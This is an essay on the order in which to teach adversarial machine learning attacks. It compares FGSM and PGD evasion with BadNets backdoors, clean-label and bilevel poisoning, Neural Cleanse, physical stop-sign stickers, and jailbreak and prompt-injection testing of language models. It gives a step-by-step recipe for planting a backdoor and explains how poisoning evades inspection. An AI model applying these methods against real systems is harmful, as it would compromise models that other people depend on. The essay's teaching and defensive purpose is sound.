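The simplest reason is popularity. In 2018, Mądry and colleagues at MIT started with adversarial examples because these had arguably received the most attention in machine learning security. Inkawhich's beginner tutorial for PyTorch uses FGSM because it is "one of the first and most popular attack methods". These are reasonable grounds for including the attacks in a course, but weaker grounds for deciding when to teach them, and the MIT reason depends on what interested researchers in 2018.

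The Idaho course focuses on adversarial examples in deep learning "due to their prevalence in modern machine learning applications", according to its syllabus, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024). "Their" could refer to deep learning models or to adversarial examples. If it refers to the models, the reason is that students will come across them everywhere, which would justify lessons on poisoning them just as well. If it refers to adversarial examples, the phrase is a claim about how often real systems face them, and the syllabus includes no evidence for it.

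The XLab team gives the fullest explanation. They chose papers for their relevance to catastrophic risks to humanity, their usefulness for teaching, or both. FGSM, black-box attacks and methods for testing image classifiers qualify as useful for teaching. The team considers this work the foundation of the field and essential to understand, even where it has no direct bearing on catastrophic risk. They designed the parts of the guide to build on one another, and they want students to practise turning a published algorithm into working code. In one exercise, students investigate why a defence based on obfuscated gradients fails, which the team hopes will help students judge other defences.

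This reason supports the order of the topics as well as their content, but the guide covers jailbreaking next, so an instructor could accept the guide's whole argument and still teach poisoning before FGSM.

Wenger's graduate course at Duke University starts with "well-understood vulnerabilities", including adversarial attacks, backdoors and membership inference, and then turns to newer problems with generative AI. Her reason supports teaching older attacks, including both FGSM and backdoors, before newer ones.

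In a 2018 reading list, Carlini is unusually explicit about prerequisites. He starts with preliminary papers, including the 2013 evasion attack by Biggio and colleagues, and for each later group he names the groups that readers should finish first. He places the PGD paper after a group on detecting adversarial examples, and the paper on obfuscated gradients after the PGD paper. The list covers only evasion, so it doesn't show whether students need any of these papers before they study poisoning.

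Some courses teach attacks, whether evasion or poisoning, only after students have trained a model of their own. *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020) does not introduce adversarial machine learning until its sixth module. In that module, students make adversarial examples that evade the malware detectors they built in earlier labs, then use adversarial training to strengthen the detectors. Mittal and Chen similarly have students use poisoning to corrupt a model they have just trained.

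Habit may influence the order as much as any stated reason. The CS 5434 slides credit lecture material from several other universities, including Jia's slides from the University of Southern California. They also credit an online tutorial on adversarial examples that Mądry and colleagues recommend to their students. A teacher preparing a first course can find ready-made derivations, pictures and working code for FGSM, and might naturally keep the order that comes with them. Because courses borrow material, their shared order may not reflect independent judgements that it is the best one.

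## Is it better to learn these attacks before poisoning and backdoors?

The popularity of teaching evasion first is weak evidence that it helps students, because courses borrow from one another. There are several plausible reasons for teaching evasion first, but some of them support teaching backdoors first about equally well.

### Reasons for starting with FGSM and PGD

FGSM is a natural exercise after an introduction to machine learning, because it reuses the backpropagation code that students have just used to train a network. A simple backdoor takes even less new code. Students edit some training images and labels and rerun the training program, so FGSM's reuse of backpropagation is no reason to think that backdoors are harder.

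An attack on a finished model also has fewer things that can vary. In *Evasion Attacks*, an educational study from Minot State University, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran PGD on an MNIST network from five random starts with a budget of 0.15. Accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%, so a student who repeats the experiment on the same network and gets 60% probably has a bug. Training is less predictable. Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or batch size to get training to converge for some of their backdoors. But students who always download a working classifier and attack its inputs may never ask who trained it.

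FGSM and PGD have one explicit budget, ε, and one result, accuracy, so a single curve of accuracy against ε describes the whole experiment. Someone who plants a backdoor has to choose a trigger, a target label and a share of the training data to alter, then report accuracy with and without the trigger. The simpler setup is easier to learn from, but students may come to treat ε as the whole threat model when it describes few real attackers.

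The result is also immediate and visible. In one example from Hummel and colleagues, the network labelled a digit "7" with 99.86% confidence, then labelled it "1" with 70.69% confidence after an FGSM step. *UKP-SQuARE* (2023), which describes a tool for teaching how computers answer questions about a text, similarly recommends that students first make a subtle change to an input and watch the answer change, then learn the technical details. In its example, replacing one full stop with the word "wore" changes the answer.

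Backdoors can be just as vivid, though. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Evasion doesn't always give a striking result either. When Hummel and colleagues added misspellings, spaces and a harmless closing phrase to spam messages, none of their examples got past the spam filter. (They wrote these changes in advance and didn't use gradients, so this says little about how the filter would do against a real attack.)

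The last reason is that attack and defence share one min-max formula, so students can attack a model and then strengthen it with much the same code. Backdoors have no defence that mirrors the attack in this way. If a company pays someone else to train its network, the attacker may be the person running the training, and the company can't rely on that person to train it more carefully. Learning FGSM and PGD first could therefore mislead students into expecting that every attack can be turned into its own defence.

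### Is evasion cheaper to run?

FGSM needs one gradient per image, while poisoning needs a whole training run. The table compares the computation required on MNIST, measured in passes. A pass is one forward and one backward computation for one image. The backdoor row assumes that the student adds 6,000 altered copies to the 60,000 training images.

| Task | Passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM on one image | 1 |
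| PGD with 40 steps on one image | 40 |
| FGSM on all 10,000 test images | 10,000 |
| PGD with 40 steps on all 10,000 test images | 400,000 |
| Ordinary training, ten epochs (runs through the training set) | 600,000 |
| Training with a backdoor, ten epochs | 660,000 |
| Adversarial training with 7-step PGD, ten epochs | 4,800,000 |

FGSM takes little compute, and so does PGD when it is demonstrated on a few images. Running PGD on the whole test set, however, takes two-thirds as much compute as training the network. Adversarial training, the defence paired with these attacks, takes by far the most.

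A PGD test can even take more passes than planting a backdoor, because a small MNIST network doesn't need ten epochs of training. Hummel and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs, or 120,000 passes, and reached 98.63% accuracy. Their PGD test used 20 steps on 10,000 images, which is 200,000 passes for each budget, or 1.2 million for the six non-zero budgets they tried. Planting a backdoor in the same network would have taken about 132,000 passes, roughly a ninth as many.

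Students probably notice the wait after each change more than the total time. Someone who tries a different ε on one image sees the result almost at once, while someone who tries a different trigger has to train the network again. But the small network used for MNIST trains quickly on an ordinary computer, so computing time is a weak reason to choose either order there. It matters more with large photographs, because few classes could train a network on them from scratch.

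### How to plant a backdoor without an input gradient

If students needed FGSM or PGD to understand backdoors, that would settle the order. The MNIST attack in *BadNets* shows that they don't. It goes like this:

1. Choose a trigger. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no clean digit contains the trigger by accident.
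2. Copy a random share of the training images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Relabel the copies. In one version, each digit gets the label of the next, so a "3" with the trigger becomes a "4".
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network in the ordinary way.
5. Measure the error rate on clean test images, which should match that of an honestly trained network.
6. Add the trigger to the test images and measure how often the network gives the attacker's label.

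The honest network had an error rate of 0.50% on clean images, and the backdoored one had 0.48%. With the trigger, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of images. Gu and colleagues also used the single-pixel trigger to test all 90 combinations of one original digit and one wrong label. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. The attack still worked when altered images made up only 10% of the training data. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but also raised the error rate on clean images.

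The street-sign results were weaker but still good enough for an attacker. Gu and colleagues used three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 87.1% to 90.2% for the backdoored ones. Only the bomb trigger lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

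None of the six steps uses an input gradient. Training computes gradients with respect to the weights, but the student's existing program already does this. A beginner only needs to understand what training and test sets are, and why a test on clean images can't reveal the problem. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody fixes adversarial examples, because people build networks to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them.

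### Clean-label backdoors

In the plain attack, the altered images have wrong labels. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defenders can often expose such images by checking whether labels and pictures match. A careful attacker therefore prefers a clean-label attack, in which every altered image keeps its correct label.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify any sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. The attacker could add the sticker to training photographs of real speed-limit signs and leave the labels unchanged. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that this usually fails because the network can learn to recognise these photographs from the sign itself, so it is unlikely to learn to connect the sticker with the label.

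One solution is to make the sign harder for a network to recognise. The attacker first changes each photograph within a small budget, as in PGD, and then adds the sticker. A person checking the data still sees a correctly labelled speed-limit sign, but the sign's usual features are now less reliable than the sticker, so a network trained on these photographs is more likely to learn the sticker. If someone later puts the sticker on a stop sign, the network may classify it as a speed-limit sign.

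To understand this clean-label backdoor attack, a student who knows PGD only has to learn that an attacker can use adversarial examples as training data, while a student who doesn't has to learn the perturbation and the backdoor together. The attack is also a poor first example because, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports, clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks that change labels.

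### Poisoning as two problems in one

Some poisoning attacks plant no trigger. The attacker alters training images so that the trained model misclassifies one particular, unaltered image.

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) writes the attack as an optimisation problem. If δ stands for the changes to the training images, the attacker wants to

choose δ to minimise loss(θ\*(δ), x_target, y_wrong),

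where θ\*(δ) stands for the weights that result from training on the altered images. Each change must stay within an L∞ budget, exactly as in PGD, and the changes are zero for images outside the attacker's control. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the inner level as training the victim's model and the outer level as updating the poisoned data in response.

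Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input, and its training data are 1, 2 and 3 for class A, and 7, 8 and 9 for class B. Training averages each class, which gives 2 and 8, and puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5. The classifier therefore assigns an input of 5.2 to class B. An evasion attacker would lower that input to just under 5.

A poisoner changes the 3 in the training data instead of the input. Raising it by 1 raises the average of class A by 1/3 and the boundary by 1/6. With a budget of 1.5, the poisoner can turn the 3 into 4.5, which still looks correctly labeled because it is on class A's side of the old boundary. The boundary then moves from 5 to 5.25, so the classifier assigns 5.2 to class A.

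The poisoner could compute the slope of 1/6 because training was a simple formula. A deep network has no such formula, so in principle finding the effect of each small change to the data requires a new training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the early bilevel attacks needed an exact solution of the inner problem. This was possible for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, which Biggio and colleagues poisoned in 2012. The survey treats most other poisoning methods as ways to avoid solving the full problem.

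*MetaPoison* (2020) uses one such shortcut. The attacker looks ahead only a few training steps and backpropagates through them to the pixels. MetaPoison was the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trained from scratch. In another method, gradient matching, the attacker chooses pixel changes so that a training step on the poisoned images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the target image with the wrong label.

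Both methods involve the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels, so students who still confuse the two will struggle. Learning PGD first lets them practice with the pixel gradient without also having to handle the weight gradient. Teachers should not present every kind of bilevel poisoning as a proven danger, though. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), it is unclear whether attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy can significantly harm deep networks in practical settings.

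### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

Input gradients also help defend against backdoors. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a method that uses them to find a hidden trigger in a finished model. It starts from the observation that a backdoor works as a shortcut. To make a model classify every road sign as "speed limit", an attacker would normally have to change a large part of each picture, but with a backdoor a small sticker is enough.

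The defender takes a set of clean images and searches, for each label in turn, for the smallest patch that gives all of them that label. The patch has a pattern Δ, which sets the colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

and the defender adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(θ, x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁,

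where t is the label under suspicion and λ sets how heavily the size of the mask counts. The model's weights stay fixed. This is close to a targeted attack, except that one change has to work on many images and a penalty on its size replaces the budget.

The defender then compares the masks. Suppose a network has five labels, whose masks have sizes 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 78, 10, 0, 10 and 20, which have a median of 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies the second median by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, and gets 14.8. Dividing the first label's distance of 78 by 14.8 gives it an anomaly index of about 5.3. Any unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as suspicious, so the first label probably has a backdoor.

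The index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks tested and below 2 for the clean versions. On MNIST, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered one had a size of 12 and appeared in the same place. But on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Checking that network took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, which a shortcut reduced to 1.3 hours. An MNIST network has only ten labels, so checking one is a realistic classroom exercise.

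Knowing about adversarial examples helps students understand why the method fails. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the method can wrongly report a universal adversarial perturbation as a trigger. Such a perturbation is a single change that causes a network with no backdoor to misclassify almost any image. On CIFAR-10, one recovered trigger looked like an airplane. The search can also stop at a poor local solution and miss a real backdoor, much as a single run of PGD can miss an adversarial example. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the method works less well on large triggers. Researchers still use it as a test, and in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) it runs for 300 steps per label.

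Students can therefore learn the basic backdoor before or after PGD. The usual order is justified only for clean-label backdoors, bilevel poisoning and trigger recovery, which are better learned after PGD.

### The case for a different start

The simplest argument for starting with backdoors is that the mathematics is easier. A student who has never seen a derivative can set a corner pixel to white, change a label and count errors. However, software can hide much of the mathematics of FGSM as well. In the lab for *AI assisted Malware Analysis*, students use the CleverHans library to make adversarial examples, so they don't have to write the attack themselves. Nor does the topic need much time. Tirmazi and Tirmazi estimate that *Part 3* of their course, which covers FGSM and PGD, takes two to three hours, including the assignment. (They promise "complete mastery" in that time, which is optimistic.)

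A better argument is that backdoors make students think about where data and models come from. Gu and colleagues looked at how people find, download and retrain public models, and compared the process to a supply chain for physical products. They also showed that a backdoor can survive retraining. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained it on clean images to recognise Swedish ones. It classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. A buyer with only clean images would have seen nothing wrong with the backdoored network.

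Practitioners may also find poisoning the more obvious threat. Kakkad and colleagues asked eight professionals with experience of neural networks which attack on such a network was most likely. Five chose poisoned training data, two chose altered inputs (evasion) and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Eight people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers don't support the idea that everyone finds evasion the natural place to begin.

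Starting with FGSM might also lead students to equate AI security with tiny pixel changes, especially if a course spends several weeks on norms and budgets, but nobody seems to have measured this. Starting with backdoors has a similar risk, because students might conclude that a model is safe if honest people trained it on clean data. FGSM is the quickest way to show them that such a model can still be fooled.

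Threat modelling guards against both mistakes, because students ask what an attacker wants and can change before they choose an attack. In *Seminar in Computer Security*, a lecture at Northeastern University, Oprea (2023) begins with the stages of learning and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Poisoning and backdoors follow, then evasion, then privacy attacks, which is the order in which the threats arise in the life of a model. But two years later, Oprea taught evasion before poisoning.

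Threat models can be a dry place to start. A lesson script from Carnegie Mellon University avoids this by opening with a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and drives through it. Students are meant to learn to explain a basic taxonomy of vulnerabilities, and the story suits that goal well because either evasion or a backdoor could explain the car's error. The professional course from Graduate School USA is more practical. It starts with an organisation's assets and trust boundaries (the points where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust) and ends with a threat-modelling workshop.

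### What classroom studies have measured

Two studies report results from people learning about AI security, and neither compares one order of topics with another.

*Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, describes a programme of lectures and labs at Loyola University Chicago. It ran as 12 workshops over six months in 2024 and as six workshops over six weeks in early 2025. The programme covered threat models before the lab on FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Five of the 26 people who enrolled in the long version finished, compared with 11 of 30 in the short one.

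In the short version of the course, the average score on 15 AI security questions rose from 20% before to 56% after. But 19 people took the first test and only 5 took the second. Those five may have been the keenest or best prepared from the start, so the rise could be partly or wholly due to the others dropping out. Their scores also ranged widely, from 3 to 14 correct answers. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the short version taught people about as much as the long one, but only two people completed the final survey for the long version, so the evidence for this is very weak.

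The evaluator's observations may be more useful to teachers than the scores. Some participants didn't know how to unzip a file, and two of the five who answered the final survey gave the lab instructions the lowest rating for clarity. Problems like these could easily matter more than whether students learn FGSM before BadNets.

Kakkad and colleagues tested their two capture-the-flag challenges on 15 students, each in a session of about an hour. Ten specialised in information security and two in AI. In the harder challenge, students poisoned a chatbot's training data to make it misclassify a product. They had 15 minutes for each challenge, and about half found this long enough for the harder one. Afterwards, more students than before agreed that such challenges are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated.

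These answers measure attitudes rather than knowledge. The study had no comparison group, and Kakkad and colleagues advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", who were likely to enjoy the puzzles anyway.

A proper test would randomly assign students to learn FGSM first or BadNets first, give both groups the same total time, and then test everyone on both topics. It should also include an unfamiliar case, such as a company that downloads a model and retrains it, to see whether students can identify the threats. Researchers would need about 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Most AI security classes are probably too small for that, so several universities would have to run the experiment together.

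### Which order suits which students?

Without such a test, instructors have to choose based on what students already know and what they need to do. For machine learning students, a sensible order is a short lesson on threat models, then FGSM and PGD, then BadNets, and finally clean-label attacks and Neural Cleanse. These students can already compute gradients, have a trained network to attack, and are the most likely to reach the advanced topics that build on PGD.

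Machine learning students may need the lesson on threat models more than security students do. In a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. But this difference is fragile. For work experience, the p-values were close, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, though they fell on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

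Security professionals have more reason to start with threat modelling and BadNets. They already know about software that contains malicious code, and a downloaded model with a backdoor is a similar problem. They can follow the whole attack without calculus and apply it to questions about suppliers and data. FGSM can come next, with a library to do the calculations, so they also learn how a model from an honest supplier can fail. Those who will test models themselves need to learn PGD, but a demonstration could be enough for the others. This order has less of an advantage if participants study machine learning in advance, as in the Singapore bootcamp.

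Mixed groups are harder to plan for. *Secure and Privacy Preserving Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Curriculum Development for Cyber Security* describes a project that divides its material into modules, partly to avoid overwhelming people with everything at once, and lets learners choose among them. That works for FGSM and BadNets, which don't depend on each other, but a module on Neural Cleanse would need both as prerequisites. A teacher could also cover the two attacks in a single lab on the same small MNIST network. Students would first turn a "7" into a "1" with FGSM, then retrain the network so that a bright corner pixel causes the same error, and then work out what access each attacker needed.

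## Do these lessons apply to deployed systems and language models?

A student who knows only FGSM and PGD would probably misjudge most real attacks. In the exercises, the attacker can read the model's weights, starts from an image chosen by someone else, and may change it only slightly. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match on a site that uses software to detect copies can't see the weights, but he can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, because his viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The software could have high robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and still miss his stream.

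*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue that most research on defences against small changes doesn't address a real security problem.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could notice. They found no convincing case. The attackers they describe have much more freedom:

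| What the attacker must preserve | Example | What he may change |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a particular picture or video | Streaming a boxing match illegally | Anything that leaves the fight watchable |
| A message or a function | Sending spam or malware | Everything else, including writing it from scratch |
| An innocent appearance | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch | His whole face, if the disguise looks real |
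| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Anything |

A subtle change can still help an attacker, since it may work for longer before anyone notices. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one.

The stop sign is the most common example in papers on adversarial examples, but it fits the small-change rules badly. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over. Similarly, if a subtle pattern makes a traffic camera misread a licence plate, a person may look at the photograph and read it correctly, so fake mud is a better choice for the driver.

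Gilmer and colleagues also tested the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which PGD seldom fools within the budget used in training. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely but not the digit, accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and found an error after a median of six attempts. A person could still read the digits, so the network's resistance to small changes did not extend to obvious but harmless ones.

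### Do attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake login pages and similar traps. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades. (*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the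 detector, which overstates the finding.)

A 2021 contest gives some idea of what attackers do when they can't see the model. Teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers often measure black-box attacks by the number of queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

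A real system also includes more than a classifier. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning at the bottom. The decision also isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message got him caught.

This evidence shows that simple attacks work, but it can't show that nobody uses gradients, because victims may not recognise an adversarial example and the phishing data cover one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and call for forensic methods to detect such attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese for it, so it adds little independent evidence.

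### Why test small budgets at all?

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the paper that introduced FGSM treated small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Real attackers don't have to stay within such small budgets. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. It is necessary because an attacker who may change a picture in any way may also change it slightly. A classifier that fails at 8/255 therefore can't be safe against someone who knows just as much about it and has more freedom to change the picture.

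A white-box test may find an adversarial example that an attacker without the weights would never find, so a model's failure on the test doesn't prove that real attackers can succeed.

The other advantage is exact comparison. Two groups that test their defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are solving the same problem, and for small networks a solver can compute the exact answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of "looks innocent to a guard". So far, though, solutions to this problem have largely failed to carry over to others as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences train directly on the small changes used in the test and seem not to help against other kinds of change.

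Such defences can make some attacks easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of clean images, compared with 4.8% for the normally trained version, so this attack needs about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find one easily and repeat it, and FGSM finds one in a single step on most undefended models. He thinks developers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect attacks. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD training lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.9 percentage points and raises accuracy under 20 steps of PGD by 42.3 points, so it reduces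 the total number of errors only if more than about 16% of images come from such an attacker. Few services face attacks that often. The threshold would be lower if errors caused by an attacker did more damage than ordinary ones, as they well might in a car.

There would be scientific reasons to run these tests even if nobody ever attacked a classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that classifiers can be more accurate than people on ordinary images, yet a small change to the images can often reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing. Robustness is therefore a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

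### What can an attacker do without the weights?

An attacker who can't read the weights can send queries to the model, or attack a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring. Measuring the input gradient of a 224 by 224 colour photograph one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries, so practical attacks change many pixels at once and keep the changes that work. The line attack on MNIST shows that a handful of queries can be enough when the change is allowed to be visible. But an operator can limit the number of queries, and Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after the first forbidden upload.

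Transfer avoids this problem because the attacker does all the calculations on his own computer. It works because different networks learn some of the same features, but it is usually less reliable than a direct attack, as the tests on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network showed.

### Stickers on real stop signs

A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Tiny pixel changes usually don't, because a camera may not even record them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore used visible patterns on road signs, some made to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. They optimised each pattern over many pictures of the sign under different conditions, so that it didn't depend on a single view.

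They attacked two classifiers of their own, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the driving tests, they filmed it with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed-limit label that they had chosen:

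| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with a faint pattern, covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These are high success rates for real objects, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues knew the weights of both classifiers and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The stickers produced some wrong label 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second, and a wrong label could be dangerous even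 if the attacker didn't choose it.

A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites an experiment in which these stickers did not fool the object detectors of the time, though Eykholt and colleagues report that they later fooled one detector with an improved version. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for stickers that would work on any road sign and tests them on Street View pictures instead of on real roads, which is safer but leaves out the camera and the car.

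Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four complete cars from 2023 and 2024. They used their own versions of three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They computed the patterns on public models, so the attacks had to transfer to the cars' own systems to work. Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transferring the same attacks between research models.

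Part of the explanation may be how the cars store what they detect. Three of the four kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had disappeared from view a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A sticker that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments works at all ten only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the sign needs to fool the car only once. With a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds 65% of the time.

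Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that did not store stop signs resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, with three runs per combination, so their figures are a rough guide to what happens on a road. But they show that a success rate measured on a classifier can't simply be applied to a car.

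### Which parts carry over to language models?

Attacks on language models have much the same parts as attacks on image classifiers. The attacker has an objective, searches for an input that achieves it, and works within some limit. A defence still needs testing by someone who has studied it. The details, however, differ a great deal:

| Part | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong label | Forbidden text, or an action that the user didn't ask for |
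| Search | Follow the input gradient | Mostly try different wordings, stories and conversations |
| Budget | ε in a stated norm | Number of attempts, time or length of text |
| Measuring success | Compare two labels | Judge the meaning of a reply |
| Adaptive testing | Design an attack for the particular defence | The same |

The search is harder because text isn't continuous. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no token one hundredth of the way from "stop" to "go". A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the loss may not change as predicted. FGSM has a milder version of this problem when ε is large. The attacker also can't try every possible text, because a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Researchers have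 used gradients to guide searches for harmful prompts, but Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

In their account, people still find the worst inputs more reliably than programs do. They invent characters for the model to play, spread a request over several messages or use the kind of persuasion that works on other people. The reverse is true of images, where PGD finds changes that no person would think of. A student who has learned to trust automated attacks could therefore run one on a language model, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

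There is also no agreed measure of a small change to a text. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a careful paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. With images, the budget keeps the correct answer the same. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack, since "dog" is then the right label. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, has no such limit. If the model should never explain how to build a bomb, any prompt that makes it do so is a successful attack, however long or strange. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, such as a short prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen to study unlimited attackers, as Rando and colleagues note.

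The success of an attack is also harder to judge for a language model than for a classifier. Checking whether a classifier returned "stop sign" is simple, but someone has to decide whether a language model's reply is harmful, and people without the right expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. Many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score even though it is useless.

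Prompt injection is easier to score, since a test can check whether the AI agent sent the email that the attacker wanted. In that respect it is the closest to an image attack, and *AutoDojo* showed that defences against it need adaptive testing just as much.

Defences for image classifiers depend on the budget. Adversarial training works on images because PGD can search the whole box of permitted changes for one that fools the network. Without a box, developers can only train a language model on attacks they already know. The model may then learn to resist those attacks and little else, as networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes do. The certificates available for images also need a defined set of permitted changes.

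### Has robustness research stopped making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. They point out that researchers still haven't solved the problem of small pixel changes after ten years, even though it had a clear goal, a simple threat model and an obvious measure of success.

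Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. One is that the problems may look harder only because researchers have moved from toy examples to real security. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't need the right answer for every input. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may well be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Image classifiers show a similar difference, since they can resist random noise and still fail under PGD.

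They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is about a real threat or about scientific understanding. An attack on a product can be worth reporting even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they favour narrow, well-defined problems and cite small pixel changes as a model. This is a stronger argument for studying FGSM and PGD than any claim that attackers use them.

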